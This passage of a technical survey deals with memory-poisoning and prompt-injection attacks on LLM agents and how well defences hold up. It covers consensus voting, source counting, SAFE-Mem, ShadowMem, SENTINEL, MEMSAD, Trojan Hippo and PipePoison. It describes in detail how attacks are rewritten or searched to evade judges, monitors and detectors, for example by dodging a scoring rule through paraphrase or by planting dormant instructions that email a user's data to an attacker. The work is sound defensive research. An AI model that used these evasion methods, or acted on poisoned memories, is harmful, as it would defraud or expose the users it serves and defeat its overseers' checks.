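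Sharma's experiments suggest that one poisoned memory is usually enough. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and 11 candidates, one of them poisoned, the attack succeeded in 37.8% of 450 trials, close to the limit of 41.5%. Draws without poison often led to some version of "I don't know", so the honest memories apparently seldom contradicted the false claim. In the same store, success rose to 80.0% with two poisoned memories and 92.7% with three. In a larger store with 20 honest memories and one poisoned one, the attack succeeded in 8.0% of trials, below the limit of 10.4%. Sharma did not test more than one poisoned memory in the larger store.

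The method of counting votes also matters. In one run of 15 scenarios, Sharma first counted answers as equal only if their text matched. The attacker won 93.3% of the votes because the malicious answers repeated one specific claim, while differences in wording split the honest vote. Counting the judge's verdicts on the same answers instead reduced this to 13.3%. That was partly luck, since repeated trials of the same set-up gave the 37.8% above. Still, a consistent minority has an advantage when honest answers vary. A-MemGuard might have a similar weakness, since its judge may base the consensus plan on coherence instead of frequency.

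To keep the limit at or below 10%, SMSR needs about 19 candidates for every poisoned memory among them, or 57 candidates for three. An attacker can add memories faster than an honest firm gathers relevant ones, so the defence also needs a way to keep the number of poisoned memories down. Sharma suggests capping how much each user may write and checking for near-duplicates. Both measures depend on knowing whether two memories come from different parties. With the draws, each query also takes ten model calls instead of one, and correct answers to ordinary queries fell from 90% to 85%.

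### Counting sources instead of entries

The obvious defence against a consensus attack is to count independent sources, so that ten notes from one website count once. This can still overcount, because one party may own several sources that look separate, and sources with different owners may copy one another.

In a Sybil attack, one party pretends to be many. The attacker in the accounting example could publish the false account number on five domains registered under different names, or send it from five free email accounts. A defence that counts sources by domain or account would count five. Sharma's write limits have the same weakness, because an attacker with five user accounts gets five times the allowance.

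Honest sources can also fail to be independent. Suppose somebody posts the false account number on a trade forum and three separately owned newsletters repeat it in good faith. Together, the newsletters provide no more evidence than the forum post. If the post has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is also a 10% chance that all three newsletters are wrong, compared with 0.1% for three independent reports that each have a 10% chance of error.

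Counting sources works better against a compromised insider with a single account, whose fifty notes would count once. An insider who also controls a shared tool or can create accounts would count as several sources. FARMA's records are all attributed to the agent, so the rule would treat them as one source, but it would do the same with the agent's genuine records of past work.

#### Collapsing copies

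A stricter rule groups memories that appear to copy one another and counts each group once. In September 2026, *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues) measured how much this helps. In its simulations, six agents shared a memory for six rounds. The agents read sources, retrieved claims that others had shared, and proposed new claims, which often restated what they had retrieved. A policy then decided which claims entered the shared memory. The researchers wrote the sources, so they knew which ones had a common origin. They ran the test on Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5.

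One policy merged near-duplicates and then required two independent groups of support. On every model, it admitted a smaller share of true claims (5% to 13%) than of false ones (12% to 31%). True claims often have a single origin too, and agents that repeat them add no independent support. Under this policy, the accounting agent would reject a genuine change of bank if only the supplier had announced it.

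Li, Wang and colleagues also used A-MemGuard's consistency check as an admission policy, and it admitted 82% to 100% of false claims. The check compares a claim with its cited sources and related memories, so a false claim can pass if its source contains the same falsehood. In these simulations, once a false claim was in the memory and nothing contradicted it, an agent that relied on the memory repeated it 97% to 99% of the time. This fits Sharma's finding that one uncontested memory can determine an answer.

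The policy with the best balance ignored the number of sources and admitted uncontradicted claims from sources labelled authoritative. It admitted 12% to 16% of false claims and 13% to 48% of true ones. But it relied on the labels, and no policy without information about the claims' true origins consistently rejected false claims across exact copies, paraphrases, and paraphrases labelled authoritative. The simulations did not include an attacker who adapts to the policy. A compromised insider with an authoritative label could get a false claim admitted without copying it.

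#### Requiring several trusted principals

A principal is a person or system with the authority to instruct the agent. The firm could require two principals to confirm any change of bank account, and five fake websites would then not count as confirmation. TMA-NM has a similar rule requiring two independent trusted sources.

This rule also stops one compromised insider from making the change alone. Signatures do not prevent this, because a valid signature only shows that an authorised party wrote the memory. Rahman and Kim make this point about hijacked plugins, whose entries carry valid signatures and can look normal. In Sharma's tests, attacks by legitimate users still succeeded 93% to 100% of the time when signatures were the only defence. Two colluding insiders would defeat a two-person rule, as would one insider with access to a colleague's account.

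A more likely problem is that the approvals share a source. Two honest employees may both confirm the new account number because both read the same fraudulent email. The firm would then have two trusted approvals that rest on one untrusted email. To make the second approval informative, the firm could require the second employee to check in another way, for example by phoning the supplier on a number already on file. The agent can enforce this only if each approval records how the person checked.

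Another way to contain an insider is to limit whose affairs each principal can decide. SAFE-Mem does this when several users share a memory. Li, Kang and colleagues tested it on GPT-4o-mini with the MINJA attack, in which an ordinary user tried to make the agent fetch the wrong patient's records. The agent still wrote code for the wrong patient on 72.4% of the victim's questions, but SAFE-Mem blocked all of it from running because the patient identifier came only from another user's memories. Without this limit, 44.4% of the attacks ran. The rule suits personal records and preferences but is harder to apply to a supplier's bank account, which many employees may need to use or update.

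#### Looking for coordination

An attacker who plants several memories may leave traces in when and how they were written. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das, ICML 2026) uses these traces to detect coordinated poisoning. When the agent retrieves a batch of memories, the defence checks whether the same writers produced them, whether they arrived in a burst, and whether they came from similar contexts. It flags coordinated-looking batches without calling a language model, sends borderline ones to a language-model judge, and lets clean ones through.

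Deshmukh and Das tested their defence, a metadata check, against 12 attacks, using four models, three retrieval methods and four datasets. It caught a median of 100% of poisoned cases, compared with 30% for a judge that examined entries one at a time. The judge caught nothing on Mistral-7B-v0.3 and 31% on Llama-3.1-70B, while the metadata check caught at least 93% on both. The defence therefore depends much less on the model's strength than A-MemGuard's judge does.

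They also calibrated the judge on clean examples so that false alarms should stay below about 8.2% on average. This guarantee assumes that future clean batches resemble those used for calibration, but batches from honest sources that share an origin may not. For example, if the supplier announces a real change of bank and four employees forward the message that morning, their notes arrive together, from similar contexts, and look much like a coordinated attack.

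A compromised insider can avoid the pattern by writing a single false memory, which needs no coordination. A patient attacker with several accounts can plant notes weeks apart, during unrelated tasks, and still have the same invoice trigger retrieval of them all. Attackers control the timing and context of their writes as well as the wording, so a high detection rate on attacks that don't try to hide these signals is weak evidence that the defence will catch attackers who know it uses them.

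## Attacks rewritten for a known defence

An attacker who can read a defence's published code can rewrite an attack to target it. On the hand-built adaptive rung, a person works out what the defence relies on and decides how to interfere with it. They may use a language model to polish the wording, but they don't use automated search to choose the approach.

These attacks do not have to be subtle. In the accounting example, a web page that mentions the new bank account in passing is subtler than one that carries the user's forged signature. The passing mention is a static attack, because the attacker would write it the same way against any defence. The signature is adaptive if the attacker added it because the firm's defence treats the user as a trusted source. An attack that testers could have written before reading about the defence belongs on a lower rung, even if it hides its purpose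 well.

### One rewrite for each signal

To build this level, testers first list what the defence bases its decisions on, such as source labels, wording or a model's verdict. They then rewrite the attack once for each item, changing only what is needed to get past that item, so that a success points to a particular weakness. Finally, they combine the rewrites, since a defence may withstand each one alone but not all of them together. Testers should also run each rewrite against an agent with no defence, because rewriting can weaken an attack, and a low success rate would then be weak evidence that the defence works.

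Li and colleagues tested SAFE-Mem in this way in October 2026, except that they report no combined attack. SAFE-Mem first gives each stored claim a kind. From weakest to strongest, the kinds are description, attribute, preference, rule and permission. A description only reports what a source said, while an attribute states a fact about someone or something. SAFE-Mem also records the claim's authority, the strongest kind that its channel can establish. The user's own messages can establish a permission, and another person in a conversation can establish an attribute of themselves. A web page, email or tool result can establish only a description. The claim then counts at the lower of the two:

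level = min(kind, authority)

A language model classifies the level of claim a request needs, using only the text of the request. SAFE-Mem then searches only claims at or above that level. For anything stronger than a description, the claim's authority must also cover the person concerned. Before a tool call, SAFE-Mem checks identifiers such as account numbers, and refuses the call if an identifier missing from the request comes only from claims that are too weak. The accounting agent could therefore repeat the account number when asked what was on the web page, but could not pay money into that account.

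Only an explicit request from the user to remember something can raise a claim's authority. A model checks the user's own sentences for such requests and does not receive any attached documents.

Li and colleagues rewrote every attack in the MPBench benchmark in four ways, using fixed templates. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate (ASR) without a defence, then the rate with SAFE-Mem.

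| Rewrite | Target | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 49.8% / 6.2% | 10.9% / 1.5% | 41.1% / 1.9% |
| The document names the account owner as its author | Authority of the source | 50.8% / 6.4% | 9.0% / 1.4% | 42.0% / 2.2% |
| The document asks the agent to remember the claim | Requests that raise authority | 63.4% / 7.6% | 30.9% / 2.1% | 46.4% / 2.0% |
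| The document presents the claim as mere background | Kind of claim | 51.9% / 6.2% | 9.9% / 1.4% | 42.6% / 2.1% |
| The document says the claim fits existing policies | Check for contradictions | 53.4% / 6.6% | 10.2% / 1.6% | 48.9% / 2.2% |

No rewritten attack raised a claim above the level of description in any run. The attackers controlled only the text of a document, and the channel had already set that text's authority. A forged signature only adds a sentence to the document, and the model that checks for requests to remember something never reads that sentence.

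The forged request had the largest effect on SAFE-Mem, raising attack success by 1.4 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini, but it also strengthened the attack against the undefended agent. SAFE-Mem let through about 12% as many attacks as the undefended agent both before and after this rewrite, so the small rise does not suggest a new weakness.

Two of the rewrites were poor tests of SAFE-Mem. One presented a claim as background, which can only lower the claim's kind. SAFE-Mem sets a claim's level at the lower of its kind and its authority, so this rewrite cannot raise the level. The other tried to evade the check for contradictions, but that check covers only claims that have passed the level check, so evading it does not help a claim that SAFE-Mem has excluded.

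A harder test paired genuine requests to remember something with hostile documents. The requests raised the user's own claims in 90% to 94% of cases and the attacker's claims in none. Users can also ask the agent to keep something from a document, and SAFE-Mem then has to decide which of the document's claims they mean. An attacker could exploit this by wording a false claim to match what a user is likely to ask for, but the hostile documents apparently came from the benchmark and were not tailored this way.

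The rewrites also did not target the model that classifies requests. If this classifier decides that a request needs only a description, SAFE-Mem admits claims from web pages. The classifier agreed with human annotators on whether a request needed more than a description in 85.3% of cases on GPT-4o-mini and 94.0% on GPT-5.6-terra. It put 44.1% of the requests targeted by credential-harvesting attacks in the description category on GPT-4o-mini, and none on GPT-5.6-terra. An attacker who knew this could target requests that the classifier tends to classify too low. The rewrites could not test this because they changed the documents and kept the benchmark's requests. Some protection would remain, since the agent also sees a marker with each claim's level, and the ASR for the original attacks was at most 11.3% for each of the seven attack goals.

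Li and colleagues prove that text from outside documents cannot be treated as more than description unless the user endorses it. The proof assumes that the software records every channel correctly. A user could break that assumption by copying an email into a message. If the software didn't recognise the pasted sentences as someone else's, it would give them the user's authority without the attacker having to forge anything.

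### Attacking two components together

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a combined attack in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*. Their defence, ShadowMem, monitors an agent during a task. A memory manager keeps notes on what the user wants and on anything suspicious, and a judge reads these notes before approving or rejecting each tool call. Wang and colleagues exclude memory poisoning from their scope, so their results do not show how well ShadowMem would protect a long-term store. The comparison is still useful because ShadowMem relies on its own memory, which an attacker can try to corrupt.

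The attacker knew ShadowMem's design, prompts and decision criteria, and a language model refined the wording of the attacks. One attack was designed to make the manager record a harmful action as authorised. Another claimed a special status that required the judge to approve everything, and a third combined the two.

In one setting, the agent ran on GPT-5.1, and the user was the attacker, who assembled a harmful result from tool calls that each looked harmless. In the other, the agent apparently ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the attacker hid instructions in tool results. The manager and judge used the small model Qwen3-4B in both settings. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for ShadowMem and two reduced versions of it.

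| Attacker's channel | Version of the defence | Original attack | Attack on manager | Attack on judge | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User messages | Manager and judge, untrained | 0.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| User messages | Trained judge, no manager | 16.7% | 16.7% | 20.8% | 25.0% |
| User messages | Manager and judge, trained | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| Tool results | Manager and judge, untrained | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
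| Tool results | Trained judge, no manager | 8.9% | 8.9% | 21.4% | 23.2% |
| Tool results | Manager and judge, trained | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The version without a manager serves as a control. The attack on the manager left that version's results unchanged in both settings, which suggests that this rewrite works through the manager rather than making the attack stronger overall. The attack on the judge raised the ASR through tool results from 8.9% to 21.4% when the judge worked alone.

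When both components were trained, the manager described the attacker's instructions in its notes as suspicious, which helped the judge resist them. The untrained manager could copy a false authorisation into its notes as if it were genuine. The untrained version's 0.0% against the original attacks is misleading, because that version let the agent complete no legitimate tasks in the user setting and only 5.4% in the other setting.

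Combining the attacks was the only change that raised the trained version's ASR, from 8.3% to 12.5%. The percentages in the user setting are consistent with a test set of 24 attacks. If so, the rise is one extra successful attack.

ShadowMem resisted hostile tool results better than malicious users because the user's request still accurately recorded what the agent was supposed to do when the attack came from a tool. A malicious user can put a false explanation for the harmful action in the request. An automated attacker that could also read the manager's notes used such explanations to reach a 25.0% success rate.

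### Defences that read the wording

SAFE-Mem assigns authority to a document without using its wording, so rewording the document does not change its authority. A defence that looks for signs of poisoning in the text gives an attacker more ways to adapt, because the attacker can try to rewrite the text without those signs.

Karamchandani and colleagues built SENTINEL to stop FARMA, their own attack, in which forged records claim that the agent has already completed a safety step. Four of SENTINEL's five layers look for forbidden words and patterns or judge a record by its declared source. FARMA avoids the forbidden words and names the agent as the source, so it gets past them. The remaining layer, called the Reasoning Guard, gives each new record up to one point for each of five signals:

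- It reads like the agent's reasoning but comes from an outside source.
- It cites more earlier runs than the memory contains.
- It contains many stock phrases typical of forged records.
- It claims a perfect result over a large number of runs.
- It opens in a way typical of forged records.

The guard multiplies the total by 0.2 and rejects the record if the result exceeds 0.5. Karamchandani and colleagues derived the list of stock phrases from an analysis of the templates that FARMA uses to write its records. The main test therefore used text from the same templates used to design the detector.

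In tests reported in July 2026, the SENTINEL defence cut the FARMA attack's success rate on a health-records agent from 100% to 0% with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate fell from 52% to 6% for a question-answering agent and from 48% to 0% for a shopping agent. SENTINEL rejected none of 326 harmless records. Removing SENTINEL's Reasoning Guard layer restored FARMA's 100% success rate on the health-records agent with GPT-4o-mini, while removing any other layer made no difference.

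The Reasoning Guard no longer gave significant protection against a paraphrased version of FARMA written with exact knowledge of the patterns that SENTINEL looks for. This test was reported as preliminary, without a success rate.

Under the scoring rule, a paraphrase could be enough to get past the guard. FARMA's initial records trigger three signals, for stock phrases, perfect results and typical openings, which together score at most 0.6. If an attacker avoids any one of them, the maximum falls to 0.4 and the guard admits the record. Using only three stock phrases would also work, because that signal would then score half its maximum and the total would be exactly 0.5.

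If SENTINEL admits the initial forged records, it could become less able to detect the later ones. Each later record cites the number of forged records that FARMA has already written. That number is correct if SENTINEL admitted the earlier records, but if it blocked them, the number is too high and triggers a signal.

#### Can a detector make evasion costly?

Gowda designed MEMSAD so that an attacker who lowers a memory's detection score also makes the agent less likely to retrieve it. In its simplest form, the score is the highest similarity between the new memory's embedding and that of any recent query:

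score(memory) = max similarity(memory, recent query)

Retrieval ranks memories by their similarity to the victim's query. If that query is in the recent history and is the closest one to the poisoned memory, the detection score and the retrieval similarity are the same number, so the attacker cannot lower one without lowering the other. Gowda's theorem extends this to any score that always rises with the similarity. It also shows that if a score lacks this property, an attacker can gradually change the embedding to escape detection while keeping the retrieval similarity high.

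The theorem gives the direction of the change but not how much it weakens the attack. Suppose the detection threshold is 0.60 and the poisoned bank-account note has a similarity score of 0.70. The attacker has to lower the score by 0.10 to avoid detection, but the agent still retrieves the note if the competing memories score below 0.60, as they may when the supplier is new.

The guarantee also assumes that the victim's query resembles recent ones. AgentPoison's trigger breaks this assumption, which helps explain why MEMSAD missed the attack under ordinary calibration. Another user working with the attacker could also distort the query history.

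The detector Gowda tested uses a different score, the average of the highest and mean similarity to all recent queries. Gowda acknowledges that the exact link no longer holds, but argues that lowering this score still lowers retrieval similarity if the two components change in roughly compatible directions. The argument appears to have a gap, because changes that meet this condition can still lower the score without lowering retrieval similarity. An attacker could make the note less similar to the firm's other queries while keeping it just as close to the invoice request. If its similarity to the invoice request stays at 0.80 and its mean similarity falls from 0.40 to 0.30, the score falls from 0.60 to 0.55 and retrieval is unaffected.

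The theorem also does not cover whole-word changes. In Gowda's synonym attack, described earlier, replacing four to five words per entry let most entries escape detection without reducing retrieval. Models trained to recognise paraphrases give synonyms almost the same embedding, so these substitutions barely change how well a memory matches a query.

The published bound suggests that the synonyms achieved less than these results imply. Each substitution changes the detection score and the retrieval similarity by at most about 0.004, so five can lower the score by only about 0.02, enough to hide only entries that were barely above the threshold. With ordinary calibration, MEMSAD missed at least 60% of each attack's entries before any rewriting, so many of the entries that escaped would probably have escaped anyway. Gowda also reports that the condition for guaranteed detection still held for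 MINJA after the substitutions. That is hard to reconcile with 80% of MINJA's entries escaping, unless the reported margin is an average or one of the guarantee's assumptions failed.

An extended version, MEMSAD+, also compares short sequences of letters, which change when a word is replaced with a synonym. It raised detection of InjecMEM from 20% to 60% for the original entries and from zero to 40% for the rewritten ones. The rewritten entries appear to be the same ones that evaded the first version, so the 40% does not measure how well MEMSAD+ would detect substitutions chosen to evade its letter comparison.

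### When defenders write the attacks

For all four defences, the team that designed the defence also wrote the adaptive attacks on it. These teams know their designs best, which should help them find weak points. But they also choose which components to attack and when to stop trying, and they have an interest in the defence succeeding. They may also miss the same weaknesses they missed during design, since they would probably have fixed any they had noticed.

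An unfavourable result from a defence's own designers is therefore more convincing than a favourable one. Karamchandani and colleagues had little to gain by reporting that a paraphrase defeated their defence. However, they report the 0% result in their abstract and the paraphrase only among the limitations. Gowda's abstract mentions the synonym attack. SAFE-Mem's steady results need more outside support, especially because two of its four rewrites had little chance of working.

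As precautions, Li and colleagues fixed all their prompts before running the tests, began with public attacks and released their code. They also used the published MINJA attack to test other teams' defences. On a health-records agent with GPT-4o-mini, A-MemGuard reduced MINJA's success from 66.7% to 26.7%, close to the 25.6% that A-MemGuard's designers had reported. Judging by the percentages, the test used only about 30 questions, so the close match may be partly luck. In Li and colleagues' test, A-MemGuard also removed 39.3% of the memories that the agent retrieved for harmless questions.

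Outsiders can also have a conflict of interest. Karamchandani and colleagues, who also tested A-MemGuard from outside, were presenting an attack meant to defeat it and a defence meant to replace it. Their implementation also differed from the original. A team with no competing defence would have less reason to prefer either result, particularly if the designers supplied the code and settings and agreed in advance to publish whatever the team found.

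Publishing the rewritten attacks would let others check the original results and measure the missing success rate for paraphrased FARMA. They would be less useful for testing the next defence, because an attack rewritten for SAFE-Mem is a static attack when run against SENTINEL. For that, researchers would also need to publish how they chose each target and rewrote the attack to suit it.

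## Attackers that search for a way through

An attacker that searches may test a defence against hundreds of variants of an attack, compared with only a few when the variants are written by hand. The attacker proposes a variant, runs it against the agent, scores the result, and uses the best variants so far to write new ones. In the accounting example, the attacker could set up a private copy of the firm's agent, show it a web page that mentions the new bank account, and look at what it saved. If the note left out the account number, the attacker would revise the page and try again.

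The score that guides the search matters as much as the variants. If it records only success or failure, all failed variants score the same and the search amounts to random guessing. A finer score can mislead the search. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, one automated attacker had to make a model produce a particular phrase, and it raised its score by repeating the phrase many times. This worked because language models tend to echo repeated text, and it revealed nothing about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

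### Four kinds of searching attacker

That study, published in October 2025, used four kinds of attacker. A gradient-based attacker uses the model's internal values to calculate which changes of wording would make the desired output more likely. A reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that the researchers retrain on the scores its attacks receive, so that it learns to write better ones. In language-model-driven search, the attacking model reads earlier attempts and feedback on them, then proposes improvements, without being retrained. The fourth attacker is a human who improves attempts by hand.

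| Attacker | Feedback needed | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | The model's internal values | About 256,000 for a 20-token text, with a standard method |
| Reinforcement learning | A numerical score for each attempt, often based on the model's output probabilities | 32 sessions of five attempts per case |
| Language-model-driven | The agent's responses and a score from 1 to 10 by a second model | Up to 800 per case |
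| Human | The agent's visible reasoning and tool calls, and whether the attack worked | Varied by person; over 500 people took part |

The gradient-based attacker was the least practical. It needs full access to the model, and the researchers called it unreliable because small changes in wording have unpredictable effects. They used it against only one defence.

### Twelve defences under search

The researchers attacked twelve defences. Three change the prompt, three train the model to resist attacks, four filter the model's input or output, and two rely on a check that the attacker is assumed not to know about. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from a published 2% to 96%. Most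 of the defences came from other teams, although one of the researchers had helped design StruQ, which failed in every case they tried.

The next table covers the defences tested on AgentDojo, except MetaSecAlign. The static attack is the benchmark's standard text. The searched attack counts as successful if a search driven by a language model found at least one working variant within 800 attempts. The median is the median number of attempts needed in successful cases.

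| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Searched | Median attempts | GPT-5 Mini: static | Searched | Median attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting (marks text by trust) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 0% | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% | 81 |
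| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% | 76 |
| MELON (hidden second run) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% | 110 |

On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never worked, even without a defence, so it could not have shown whether any of the defences helped. The searched attack succeeded less often on both models with PIGuard, but PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. The researchers conclude that the two prompting defences add no robustness. This fits the Gemini results, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the searched attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. That may be a real effect, or it may reflect the large differences the researchers saw between search runs.

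Humans did better still. In each of the 29 scenarios that both humans and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

#### From altered images to agents

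Researchers had learned the same lesson from adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argued that anyone who proposes a defence must also try an adaptive attack on it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

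Tramèr and Carlini also worked on the 2025 study, in which automated attackers broke most of the defences. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because people still chose an attack for each defence and wrote the scoring rules. The reinforcement-learning attacker also received the methods section of the paper describing each defence. Such information helped the search against MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request, and flags a possible attack if the same tool call appears in both runs. Without a description of MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers provided one, the search soon produced attacks that stayed inactive during summarising, and success rose to 95%.

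### More rounds, more attackers

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li, measures what a test misses if it stops after the first attempt. It sets language-model attackers against language-model defenders in 21 scenarios. The attacker sees how the defender responded and can change its approach over 15 rounds, while the defender treats every round as a new conversation. The attack success rate was 0% to 1% when only the first round counted and 8.3% to 19.0% over 15 rounds, with the same scenarios, models and scoring.

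Part of this rise may come from having 15 tries instead of one. A control with 15 unrelated attempts would separate the effect of repetition from that of adaptation, which this comparison doesn't do. The defenders had no memory, so the benchmark does not test memory poisoning. A defender that remembered earlier rounds might become more cautious, or the attacker might use those rounds to plant malicious content in its memory.

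Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them found alone, so a suite that searches with one model may miss weaknesses that another would find. Averages also hid large differences between defenders. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, at 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario the attackers succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. The published totals imply about 15 attacks per defender in each scenario, so those percentages correspond to nine successes against Opus and one against GPT-5.4.

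### How far the lesson carries over to memory

*The Attacker Moves Second* tested defences against jailbreaks, where the user tries to get forbidden content from a model, and against prompt injection. None of these defences protects long-term memory, and the attacks took effect in the same session in which the model read them.

The lesson carries over best to memory defences that judge text. PIGuard and PromptGuard are among the filters that researchers have tried against memory poisoning. An attacker can also search for wording that may get past a language-model judge, whether the judge screens new memories or compares them as A-MemGuard's does.

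This result carries over less well to defences that ignore wording. The researchers left out systems such as CaMeL, which plan their actions before reading untrusted content, because the attacks could not have succeeded against them in most of the chosen scenarios. SAFE-Mem and TMA-NM resemble these systems in that rewording a web page cannot give it authority. A search could still target their weaker parts, such as SAFE-Mem's request classifier or the step in which TMA-NM works out which memory supplied a value. The 90% success rates do not show how often that would work.

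Searching is also harder when the target is a memory. The attacker in the accounting example would have to wait five weeks, until the next invoice was due, to learn whether one web page had worked. At that pace, a search with 800 attempts would take about 77 years. The attacker could try many firms at once, but each failed attempt might leave a note that affects the next attempt.

The attacker also learns little from the result about why an attack failed. An attack that never gets written to memory and one that fails only when the agent uses the memory both end with no payment, although the second is much closer to working. The same attack can also give different results depending on what else is in memory. Both problems give the attacker a reason to work on a private copy of the agent, where weeks can be simulated in minutes, each attempt starts with a clean memory, and the attacker can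 inspect the memory after every step.

### Trojan Hippo: one email and a long wait

*Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, May 2026) tested this kind of search against an email assistant with long-term memory. The attacker can send the user an email but cannot touch the memory, the user's messages or the agent's software. When the agent reads the email, it may store a hidden instruction. The instruction stays inactive until the user discusses finance, health, tax, legal matters or identity documents, and then leads the agent to email the user's message to the attacker.

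The attacker knows the system prompt, the tools and the type of memory, but not the model's internal values. In a real attack, the only feedback would be whether stolen data arrived, so Das and colleagues ran the search on a training copy of the agent. A language model proposed new versions of the email, the software ran each one in a fresh environment, and a second model scored it from 1 to 10 and explained why it had failed. The search kept candidates of different lengths and styles so that it would not converge too early on one approach.

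They repeated the search for each combination of topic, memory type and defence. Each search used one training case, and they then tested the best email on four new cases with different names and wording. There were five topics, so each figure below is based on 20 cases. The model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 100 harmless sessions separated the email from the sensitive conversation.

| Defence | List edited by the agent | Mem0 | Stored text chunks | Recent history only |
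|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 80% | 85% | 100% |
| Store only the user's messages | Not applicable | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Store nothing after reading the inbox | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Limit each memory to 80 characters | 85% | 20% | 30% | Not applicable |
| Block sending after contact with untrusted content | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Das and colleagues built both the attacks and the defences. The length limit was meant to separate the instruction from its trigger, but it did not protect the list, probably because the agent receives the whole list every time and can read short entries together. Storing nothing after an inbox visit should have stopped every attack, but one in 20 still succeeded with two of the memory types. The success rate was also 5% for an agent with no memory. These attacks may have succeeded because the agent opened the attacker's email again during the later conversation.

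Blocking all outgoing email once a session included untrusted content stopped every attack, but the agent could no longer answer an email it had just read. When the agent stored text chunks, its average success rate on seven kinds of ordinary task fell from 99% to 71%. When it stored only the user's messages, the rate fell only to 89%, and this smaller loss came from requests to recall the agent's own earlier suggestions.

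On GPT-5 Mini, the length limit and the block on sending both reduced success to 0% for the list and for Mem0, but the two results mean different things. Ordinary software enforces the block, so no wording can change it as long as the software recognises untrusted content correctly. The length limit only makes the attack harder to write, and a longer search might have found a version short enough to work. Das and colleagues stopped each search at a perfect score or a maximum number of rounds, but do not report that maximum.

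A rule can also be tested without a search. *PerMIT* (2026) presents a later memory defence and tests it with the Trojan Hippo benchmark and a direct probe. In the probe, the defence's reader component fills in an address from memory, and the test software then tries to pass the result to the email tool. This tests the final barrier even if no attack has caused the model to send anything.

#### Noise in the search

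Das and colleagues also found that the order of the harmless sessions could decide the outcome. They shuffled the 100 sessions 20 times for two of the undefended memory types. When memory held only recent history, the attack succeeded in every case in 14 shuffles and much less often in the other six. The standard deviation of the success rate across shuffles was 33 percentage points for recent history and 43 for stored text chunks. A search that tries each variant once may therefore discard a good attack or keep a weak one that succeeded by chance, but testing each variant several times uses the budget faster.

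### Optimising writing, retrieval and use together

PipePoison (Zang and colleagues, September 2026) is an attack in which the attacker publishes a document but cannot query the victim's agent. The attacker therefore does all the optimisation on local copies, which the researchers call shadow systems, and deals with the lack of feedback by scoring the three stages separately.

Each attempt gets a score between 0 and 1 for writing (w), retrieval (r) and use (u). For use, the software runs the query with and without the poisoned memory and compares the answers. The search then calculates a loss for each stage:

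writing loss = 1 − w

retrieval loss = w × (1 − r)

use loss = w × r × (1 − u)

The search revises only the part of the attack responsible for the largest loss. Suppose the agent saved little of the false bank account, so that w = 0.3, and did not retrieve the note, so that r = 0. The losses are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the largest comes from writing, so the search works on that first. A search that picked the lowest score would work on retrieval instead, and might bring back a note without the account number.

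Zang and colleagues measured how much this feedback helped on an agent that used Mem0, the LangGraph framework and GPT-5.4. When the search used only the success or failure of the whole attack as feedback, the final attack worked in 43% of cases. Separate scores for each stage raised this to 52%, and ordering these scores through the losses raised it to 73%.

Ordering the losses did not help by itself when the victim's system differed from the shadow systems. The attack succeeded 41% to 45% of the time with ordered losses, compared with 48% to 54% with unordered scores. Success reached 67% to 69% only when the search also gave more weight to the stages and shadow systems where the attack was doing worst. Keeping the configuration secret therefore protects an agent only partly. In a wider set of tests, PipePoison succeeded in 58% to 64% of cases when the victim's model, embedding model, memory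 software and agent framework were all absent from the shadow systems.

The search normally stops when a combined score reaches 0.7. Raising this threshold to 0.9 increased the attack's success rate from 73% to 91% on a system that matched the copies, but reduced it to between 46% and 58% on different systems, because the attack had fitted the copies too closely.

The researchers also ran PipePoison against eight defences, and it succeeded in 41% to 66% of cases, compared with 67% to 73% without a defence. Merging or removing contradictory memories worked best, lowering the success rate to between 41% and 48%. The rate was 51% to 57% with A-MemGuard and 51% to 56% when memories from tools were labelled as untrusted. But the search had run only on undefended shadow systems, and the attacker knew nothing about the defences. PipePoison was therefore a static attack against each defence, even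 though a search had produced it. An attacker who added A-MemGuard to the shadow systems might do better, but these results don't measure how much better.

### Why the budget has to be stated

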